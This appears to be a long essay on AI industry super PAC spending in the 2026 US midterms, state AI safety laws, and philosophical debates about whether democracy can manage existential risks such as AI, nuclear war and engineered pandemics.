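Two political networks spent most of the money that AI interests put directly into the 2026 congressional races. Both used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that its funding included $25 million from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of that network, raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. Both AI companies say they are independent of the groups.

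The networks also disagree about who should make the rules. Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Anthropic has supported state laws in California and New York.

By the end of the campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These are large sums for a single issue, but the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

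The two networks competed mostly in primaries, where a small electorate makes it easier for money to affect the result. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal election records for the news site The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the analysis found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

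Much of the advertising was not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One told Utah voters that a Democrat had stood up to Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Los Angeles Times found similarly generic messages about jobs and drug companies from both networks. A voter could support an AI company's preferred candidate without learning that AI was involved.

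### The main contests and what November showed

The most expensive contest was the June primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for a seat in Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on it, according to federal records. The table includes this race and five others, using figures from NDTV Profit, from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The amounts are approximate because the reports use different counts.

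| Candidate and contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $8 million against him by Leading the Future; $15 million for him by Public First | Lost |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for her by two industry-backed committees | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, California House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
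| Byron Donalds, Florida governor | More than $2 million for him by Leading the Future | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6 million for her by Public First | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz, Florida House | More than $300,000 for him by Leading the Future, spent in the primaries | Won |

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won in November, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, and two races were undecided.

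These success rates of 59% and 85% do not measure what the money achieved, because a group can reach a high rate by choosing likely winners. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. If 36 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win anyway, it would have won only five of the other 12 races. Spending more also doesn't guarantee victory, as Bores lost even though his side had nearly twice as much money.

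The national result is just as hard to interpret. Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, and several had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio. But about nine in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, though, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them.

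Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters were deciding only on data centres. They approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, according to Talking Points Memo, though trackers' counts differ. Isolating the effect of the super PACs would require comparing similar districts with and without their advertising, ideally with the districts that receive it chosen at random.

The campaign changed the behaviour of some donors and candidates. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. Leading the Future had spent money on Donalds, but he still supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending. They might, but an industry that mainly wants to block a law needs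 to influence far fewer lawmakers than opponents trying to pass one.

### What lawmakers have said about extinction

A few politicians now talk openly about human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected it because he wanted the United States to lead in AI. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

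Individual arguments can also affect what politicians propose. Yudkowsky says that he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

In the United Kingdom, the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament, from several parties, to support a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They make up fewer than one in ten of all members, and signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting against their party's leaders. The UK government has still not introduced the AI bill it promised.

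### What existing legislatures have passed

Some legislatures have acted without electoral reform. After the 2024 veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before releasing them. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

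New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A state office will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face criticism but no legal penalty. After the November elections, Trump was still refusing to put stricter oversight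 into law.

The state laws address some ways AI could end humanity. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons and a developer losing control of its system. The threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so the definition also covers disasters that humanity would survive and could learn from. If a company reported that an AI system had briefly escaped its control, regulators and other companies could fix the weakness before a more capable system escaped.

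But neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a dangerous model. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns more than $500 million, and it might be less than the cost of delaying a product by a day. Reporting an incident within 24 hours would be useless if the first serious incident killed everyone.

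These state laws are more useful if AI systems cause small disasters before large ones, because officials could then use the reports to justify stronger rules. They do very little against the danger Yudkowsky describes, in which developers get no second attempt and a system in any country could kill everyone. Congress could also weaken these duties by passing the kind of federal law that Build American AI wants, which would override the states' rules and might not replace them with stricter ones.

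## Whether the reforms are compatible with political equality

Political equality means that citizens have an equal vote and an equal right to stand for office. Campaigning through existing elections leaves everyone with one vote. Several other reforms would not, because they give more power to the young, to people who pass an exam, or to guardians of future people. A reformer who wants to weaken political equality has to show both that survival is worth the loss and that the loss would make survival more likely.

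### Rawls's choosers and existential risk

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, including their wealth, religion and generation. He thought they would insist on a set of equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty, which means one vote each and equal access to public office. On this view, democracy is a requirement of justice as well as a useful way to govern.

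Porter and Gibbons accept Rawls's method but dispute this result. They reason in four steps:

1. The choosers want principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. They might belong to any generation, so they cannot favour the present one.
2. They would therefore care greatly about existential risk, which threatens people's lives and basic needs. Rawls himself ranked meeting basic needs above the equal liberties, because people need them met before they can make use of their rights.
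3. It is doubtful that democracy always minimises this risk. Voters know little, pay no personal price for reasoning badly about politics, and reward short-term results. Some liberal but non-democratic system might do better.
4. The choosers therefore have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to let societies try other systems.

Porter and Gibbons call this position political experimentalism. It would not permit a dictatorship, because every system would still have to respect freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the rest of Rawls's requirements. Unequal political power would also have to benefit the people who had less of it, by better protecting their lives and other liberties. An epistocracy, which gives more power to people judged more knowledgeable, might meet these conditions, and so might a legislature chosen by lot.

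They do not say which system is safest, and allow that it might be democracy. They also accept that other considerations could outweigh their reason, including the effect of unequal votes on citizens' self-respect, which they do not try to assess.

To show how they can doubt democracy without knowing of anything better, they describe a man who must bet on several horse races before he can inspect all the horses. He sees one limp past with three legs in casts. The others may be in worse condition, but he still has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

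The same doubt applies to almost any institution. Nobody knows that a free press always minimises existential risk, since a newspaper could print instructions for making a pathogen, so the choosers would also have some reason not to require a free press. Porter and Gibbons accept that other requirements of justice might have to go if they also hinder prevention. A reader alarmed by this can conclude that doubt alone is a weak reason to give up a basic liberty, and ask for evidence that a particular alternative is safer.

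### Whether crowds or reforms could make democracy safe enough

One reply is that voters can be wiser together than individually. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this. If 10,001 people each have an independent 51% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time.

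Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters have even a 50% chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk. Voters also influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The right option is often missing from the ballot. Other defenders of democracy argue that a diverse group can outperform a few experts, but this too is true only if the members are competent enough. Voters who follow a party or commentator must first find out who deserves their trust, and many will not make the effort.

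Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that experts may not be much better than anyone else at problems concerning the distant future. If so, excluding ordinary voters would lose diversity and gain little knowledge. The disagreement described earlier between specialists and skilled forecasters about the chance of extinction is consistent with this. Their suggestion is a reason not to hand power to experts, but it doesn't show that the majority will be right. If each voter has a less than 50% chance of being right, adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

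Another reply is that reforms could correct democracy's faults. Porter and Gibbons consider six reforms, including constitutional protection for future generations, ombudsmen to enforce it, and quotas for young legislators. They object that such reforms make politics more concerned with the future but no better informed, and might produce only "ignorant and irrational long-termism". Age-weighted voting and youth quotas also violate equal political liberty, so they cannot be used to defend it.

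They expect more from randomly selected bodies, whose members hear experts and deliberate, but they think a body that screened out especially ignorant and irrational citizens might do even better. They may be right, but as with voter exams, nobody yet has a reliable test of judgement about rare disasters.

### What equal votes protect

According to Barrett and Schmidt, the philosopher John Halstead argues that nearly all major theories of democracy can be overridden when the stakes are very high. Most defenders of democracy value equal votes partly for their own sake and partly for their results. If enough lives depend on a decision, the results should come first. Human survival could then justify unequal power in principle, so the dispute is largely about what unequal power would do in practice.

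Giving some people a second vote would have some immediate effects. Rawls thought that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on public recognition as equal citizens. Someone who gets one vote while a neighbour gets two knows that the state ranks their judgement lower. Porter and Gibbons answer that unequal power need not deny anyone's equal moral status. For example, judges have powers that other citizens lack, and Rawls accepted that. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge's power belongs to an office with public duties, whereas a second vote is a personal privilege.

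People with less political power are also easier to harm. A government choosing a site for a dangerous laboratory would lose the fewest votes by building it among people whose votes count for half. Political experimentalism forbids inequalities that hurt those with less power, but someone has to enforce that rule, and the people it protects would have the least say in choosing the enforcer. There is a precedent in the American South, where officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

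Giving some voters extra votes also makes mistakes harder to reverse. Suppose an experimental system gives 40 of 100 voters two votes each, for a total of 140 votes. If 59 voters want to return to equal votes, nine with two votes and 50 with one, their proposal gets 68 votes and fails, although most of the voters support it. An automatic end date would reduce this problem, provided that the people who benefited from the experiment could not extend it.

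### The call to democratise decisions about risk

Cremer and Kemp want to spread power over dangerous technologies more widely. They think the main creators of the hazards are military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. Giving more power to a small group could therefore reward those who cause the danger.

They want citizens' assemblies to discuss which futures people prefer, and would submit policies for reducing existential risk to such assemblies and then to a wider public for approval. They also want researchers on existential risk to come from a broader range of backgrounds. They criticise Ord's *The Precipice*, for instance, for recommending research into safe AI instead of a moratorium or surveys of citizens, although Ord considers AI the largest danger of the coming century.

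Cremer and Kemp argue partly that decisions about dangerous technologies involve values as well as facts. Scientists can estimate how likely a laboratory is to leak a pathogen, but not how much risk is acceptable in return for a new vaccine. They also think diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters would block extreme measures because they would be among the victims. As evidence, Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

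Public caution is not always a dependable safeguard. In 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Caution can also be misplaced. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is far too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, and similar wariness could delay a useful vaccine. Voters also often fail to notice the danger of a reckless policy, and then they cannot stop it.

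In *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, Špecián also defends democracy, but admits that its present form may not cope with "anthropic risk", meaning danger from human activity. He defines democracy as a way of making collective decisions in which all members of society can take part and no outsider imposes the result. He argues that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, so a small ruling body will miss much of it and may make catastrophic mistakes.

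The scattered knowledge helps only if people's errors are random and they sincerely try to be right. Špecián thinks both conditions often fail, because people give more weight to evidence that confirms their beliefs and use political statements to show loyalty to their group. Social media make the second habit worse by keeping a searchable record of what people have said.

His remedy is to test many more designs for democracy in a "digital playground", modelled on online games with very large numbers of players. Groups would adopt different voting rules, and people could move to the groups that worked best. Like political experimentalism, this would let societies learn by trial and error, but every design would have to include all its members.

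Testing in a game is attractive because a failed experiment does little damage. The low stakes also make the results less convincing, because players who can start again have little reason to treat a simulated plague like a real one. Špecián calls his proposal a highly preliminary sketch.

### What comparisons of governments can show

Democracies have a good record on problems that people can observe. They tend to be richer than autocracies, protect human rights better and rarely fight one another. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, an index by the writer Roman Krznaric, who found a strong positive correlation between index scores and democracy.

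These correlations do not show that equal votes are responsible. Porter and Gibbons note that many scholars credit liberal institutions for democracies' peace and prosperity, and a country could keep those institutions while weighting its votes. They also cite Stefan Wurster, who argues that democracies handle environmental problems better only when the problems are local or technically easy to solve. Engineered pandemics are not local, and preventing them is technically difficult.

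The comparison is hard even for COVID-19, a disaster that everyone could see. Governments reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease for 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in those years than would have without the pandemic. A ranking of governments by reported deaths would therefore favour those that hid deaths or failed to count them. Democracies undercounted too. The organisation's estimate for India was 4.7 million, about ten times the official figure.

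Democracies also differed greatly from one another. New Zealand and Taiwan kept deaths low in those two years, but both are islands, which made it easier to close their borders. The United States, which is richer than either, suffered far more. A fair comparison would have to account for age, wealth, geography and health care quality as well as the political system.

China's response to COVID-19 shows that an autocracy can act forcefully once its leaders accept that a danger is real, but that its officials may punish people who try to tell those leaders about it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. The state then imposed strict controls that kept infections low for most of the next three years, and abandoned them in December 2022. An early warning could determine whether a humanity-ending technology is stopped in time.

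Comparisons of this kind cannot settle which system is best at preventing extinction. If one system kept the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 0.05%, the chances of surviving 80 years would be about 92% and 96%, so surviving that long would be almost no evidence of which system humanity had. Countries also can't be treated as separate experiments, because an extinction caused by one would kill the citizens of all the others. The record of existing autocracies is poor evidence about a liberal epistocracy, which no country has tried.

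### Preventive policing in a vulnerable world

Some dangers might require far greater sacrifices than giving up equal votes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed these materials from circulation, and somebody would eventually have used them to destroy a city.

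Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries cannot reliably solve their most dangerous common problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

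The hypothesis covers more than extinction. Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If the hypothesis is true, ordinary policing may not be enough. In the earlier example, one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, which makes 8,000 potential attackers. If police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. If each person tried once and a single success could end humanity, keeping the chance of extinction below 1% would require each attempt to have less than about a one in 800,000 chance of getting past the police.

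Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might come closer to that standard. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send police or a drone. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Preventing wars between states would also require much stronger global governance.

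Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread within hours. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and using little of its power until an emergency. He recognises that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. As a safeguard, several independent bodies might have to approve its use beforehand. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also suggests smaller steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and allowing only a few closely monitored suppliers of DNA.

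The risk of tyranny could cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance reduced the chance of extinction this century from 3% to 1% but added a 2% chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny, the total existential risk would be no lower. Someone who thinks tyranny is better than extinction might still accept this. But the people who controlled the system could use it to find and stop anyone who tried to remove them, so a mistake might last as long as humanity did.

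Cremer and Kemp doubt that the system would even make people safer. They see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and note that the states and companies most likely to run it are often the ones developing dangerous technologies. They would rather ban or delay the technologies themselves, and cite a 1976 treaty that banned the use of environmental modification in war and seems to have curtailed research on it. Bans would be much less useful against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

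Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression could increase the number of attackers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The novel illustrates this danger but doesn't show how common it is. But if surveillance doubled the number of attackers to 16,000, the police would have to halve the share they missed to keep the world as safe as before.

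Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. This could reduce the need for broad surveillance, although a detailed map of dangerous inventions would also help an attacker.

### Emergencies that do not end

A democracy could move towards tyranny without choosing a surveillance state. In *Risks posed by political extremism*, a transcript of a talk, Dvorsky (2009) warned that politicians frightened by existential risks might lose faith in democratic remedies and suspend elections or ban protests. Like Ćirković, he expected persecution to give some people more reason to use weapons of mass destruction.

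Cremer and Kemp call governments' habit of using emergencies to reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". Their main example is the threat of nuclear war, which the United States used to justify greater secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity and size of the disaster. The provisions may not have caused those deaths, because badly prepared governments might both use more emergency provisions and protect people less well.

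Some philosophers think a grave enough threat makes such powers legitimate. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that climate change may be a continuing emergency that permits measures people would normally call authoritarian. Supporters could extend his argument to existential risk. But emergency powers are easiest to justify when the danger will soon pass, and the danger from a humanity-ending technology could last as long as people know how to make it. Barrett and Schmidt warn that a perpetual emergency would invite abuse and could lead to lasting totalitarian rule.

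A narrower law could let a government act quickly, but only for a limited time. It might let health officials close a laboratory immediately, require a court to review the closure within a week, and end the closure after a month unless the legislature voted to extend it. Officials would still have to persuade judges and legislators, who could refuse to keep the laboratory closed.

### Which reforms make power unequal

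Most of the reforms described in earlier sections need no surveillance or emergency rule, and many leave votes equal.

| Effect on political equality | Reforms |
|---|---|
| Votes stay equal | Compulsory voting, ranked-choice voting, independent redistricting, audits of party promises, agreements between parties, research offices, impact statements, advisory citizens' assemblies, one future vote for everyone |
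| Unelected people gain a check | A house for future generations with a veto, a commissioner who can delay bills, an inspectorate that can block the release of AI systems, compulsory screening of candidates |
| Votes become unequal | Age-weighted voting, extra votes for parents only, votes cast by guardians, voter exams, plural voting |

Requiring Congress to authorise a first nuclear strike would distribute power more equally, because representatives of the whole country would make the decision instead of one person.

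Some proposals are harder to classify, such as quadratic voting, which Špecián lists among the promising reforms. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and the votes a person can cast on an issue equal the square root of the credits they spend on it. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on pandemic prevention or one vote on each of 100 issues. Everyone starts with equal resources, but people who spend more credits on a question have more influence over it.

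Replacing elections with a lottery gives people an equal chance of power instead of an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons list such systems among the non-democratic alternatives, while Špecián treats a similar proposal as a democratic reform. Whether a reform is "undemocratic" can therefore depend on the definition of democracy.

Democracies already have unelected checks, such as courts that can strike down laws. Rawls thought judicial review could be just if it protected citizens' other liberties. An inspectorate takes little power from voters if its mandate is narrow and the legislature can overrule it. Compulsory screening of candidates is a more serious limit on voters' power because it can remove someone most of them want, so an independent court should at least hear appeals.

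Of these reforms, unequal voting needs the most evidence, because the people who lose influence also lose some of their ability to undo the change. Its supporters would have to show that the group given more voting power chooses safer policies, and the evidence described earlier on age and political knowledge does not show that.

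## The objection that the reforms are radical

People who value stable government may find a reform alarming even if it leaves every vote equal. Votsis expects critics to respond, "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The saying combines two claims: that the present political system works, and that changing it is riskier than keeping it. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, since someone who thinks the system works badly may still fear that reformers would make it worse.

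A critic can make a strong case that the reforms are risky. Elected governments have replaced bad leaders peacefully, come through the Cold War without a nuclear war, and cooperated with hostile states to eradicate smallpox. Nobody fully understands which of their rules and habits made this possible. Reformers want to replace some of those rules with designs that few countries have tried, and if this damages whatever has kept the danger in check, there may be no chance to restore it.

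### Burke and Popper on changing institutions

The classic statement of this caution is the politician Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke argued that a mob can pull down more in half an hour than foresight can build in a hundred years, and that the faults of old institutions are often easier to see than their benefits. In a passage that Libertarianism.org reprints in *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he added that a state's prosperity may depend on obscure causes that seem unimportant at first. He believed that government takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, so people should use "infinite caution" before demolishing an arrangement that has served society tolerably well for ages.

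The danger of the US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is obvious today, but a careless reform could remove the protection that this authority gives against commanders who might launch weapons on their own.

Burke accepted gradual reform based on practical experience. His argument is also weaker where such experience is missing. The US Constitution is more than 150 years older than the atomic bomb, so its long success at other tasks is poor evidence that it can prevent human extinction. A follower of Burke might also argue that anyone cautious about new voting rules should be at least as cautious about new pathogens.

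The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "Utopian" social engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, sets out three of his reasons:

- Rebuilding a society harms many people for a long time, so its leaders will need dictatorial power to overcome resistance.
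- The work takes generations, and later leaders may reject the original blueprint.
- Nobody has the knowledge to predict the results of such sweeping changes.

Alexander thinks the third reason is the most important, and illustrates it with the Soviet Union. Soviet planners judged success partly by how much raw material factories used, so factories made bigger sofas, and chandeliers so heavy they were at risk of falling from the ceiling. The proposed house for future generations could fail in the same way if its members' pensions depended on a badly chosen target.

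Popper preferred "piecemeal" engineering, which tackles the most urgent evils one at a time with plans for single institutions, such as health insurance or a court. A research office or a citizens' assembly fits this description. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper even counted constitutional reform as piecemeal if reformers acted cautiously and prepared for surprises. He objected to changing so much at once that nobody could tell which change had caused which result. That objection applies to Votsis only if he wants officials, parties and voters to face new rules at the same time.

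### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The claim that the system works relies heavily on humanity's survival so far. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a long period without nuclear use would be if the danger were high.

If the risk of nuclear use in war is 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without it is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is 0.999⁸¹, or about 92%. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally probable should now think the lower one has about a 68% chance of being right.

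The difference between an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.1% matters because they imply a 56% and an 8% chance of nuclear use in the next 81 years. It would take about 254 years without nuclear use for the record to be ten times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. The record is much better evidence against very high risks, since at 10% a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be about 1 in 5,000.

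Published estimates do not settle the matter either. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* lists several, most of them between 0.1% and 1.4% a year, but the widest range runs from 0.0001% to 7%. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. He notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in the modern era. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would be roughly one in five, even if nothing had made such wars less likely.

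Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have a shorter record and are changing faster. A safe decade with weak AI systems is little evidence that a decade with much more capable ones would be safe.

### Whether survivors should correct for their own survival

The calculation treats survival like any other evidence. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes.

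Their main example concerns supervolcanoes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge eruption in each period of history, and 90% of these eruptions kill everyone. Of 1,000 planets, 500 would have no eruption in a given period, 450 would have one that killed everyone, and 50 would have one that people survived. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their records. Survivors who took one in 11 as the true rate of eruptions would underestimate that rate by a factor of 5.5.

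Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out how long the planet's people have lasted, which survivors know as well as the number of eruptions. If the true rate were 50%, only about one planet in 700 would still have people after 11 periods, compared with about 39% of planets if the rate were one in 11.

Suppose a planet's record shows one harmless eruption in 11 periods. That record is about 72 times as likely at a true rate of one in 11 as at a true rate of 50%. The survivors should therefore believe the observed frequency. If the rate were high, a planet that survived could still have few eruptions in its record, but it would be very unlikely to survive for so long.

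Thomas supports this with a story about two observers. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

In *datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight says the decades without nuclear war should modestly lower people's estimates of the risk. The essay *we live in the luckiest timeline* takes the opposite view, which many people find intuitive. It argues that people can learn almost nothing about extinction risks from having survived them, since they could never find themselves in a world where they had not. Dynomight responds with the example of someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing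 without a rope, and after a few months declares the hobby safe. His survival is some evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons to think he will soon die.

Thomas's argument seems right, but the nuclear case does not depend much on it. A contributor to the discussion *nuclear war anthropics* points out that a nuclear war could destroy several countries and leave survivors elsewhere. If one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, then among histories with survivors, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 48% at an annual risk of 1%, and 93% at 0.1%. Such a record would still be almost twice as likely at the lower risk. Counting only histories with survivors would make the record worthless as evidence only if every use of nuclear weapons in war killed everyone, but people survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

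The dispute matters more for a technology whose first serious failure would kill everyone. Even if Thomas is right, a few decades without such a failure cannot show whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%.

### Near misses

Counting wars leaves out the times one nearly started. On 9 November 1979, computers at the US air defence command falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked satellites and radar, which showed no missiles, and realised within minutes that the warning was false.

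On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His superiors might have waited for confirmation even if he had told them the attack was real, so nobody knows how close this came to war.

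The most dangerous known incident took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member said that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Others on board gave different accounts.

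In 1979 and 1983, equipment or procedures failed and people caught the error. Better software and more reliable satellites could prevent such incidents. The 1962 crisis, however, had political causes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade in response. Their decisions put armed crews who could not contact their own governments within range of each other.

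Political decisions also ended the crisis. Kennedy spent days discussing the options with advisers, several of whom at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, and then he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. This supports making leaders consult others before they act. That safeguard has limits, though, because a rule about presidents would not have restrained a Soviet submarine captain.

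Defenders of the present system can point out that someone stopped the danger each time. Bostrom thinks humanity has simply been lucky with technology, but Ćirković replies that luck is notoriously hard to prove. Rendall thinks people wrongly treat skill and luck as alternatives. A safe flight depends mostly on a good pilot and a well-designed aircraft, but planes occasionally crash, so each safe landing also involves a little luck. If each of the three incidents had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all three was about 73%, which made survival likely but the danger still far too high.

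Repeated success can even make a system less safe. According to Rendall, NASA officials became more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle as one flight after another returned safely, until the Challenger disaster of 1986.

The public's tolerance of nuclear weapons is not good evidence that people think the system works. In two 2018 surveys, Americans put their lifetime chance of being affected by a nuclear attack at close to 50%. When researchers in the 1980s asked people why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Rendall adds that nuclear deterrence gives each generation immediate benefits, such as status and perhaps a lower risk of conventional war, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations.

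### The reversal test

Even if the present system is unsafe, changing it might be worse. But people also tend to overrate what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with very reliable service and some with much less reliable service. Among those with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among those with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted to pay for the better service.

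Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is the best. Most possible amounts are not the best one, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

For example, suppose a legislature's budget office counts a law's effects over ten years, and a critic opposes extending this to 20. If the critic doesn't think five years would be better either, they have to explain why ten is right. They might say that five years would miss the cost of most building projects, while forecasts beyond ten are too unreliable to use. That is a proper reason, and others can check it by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

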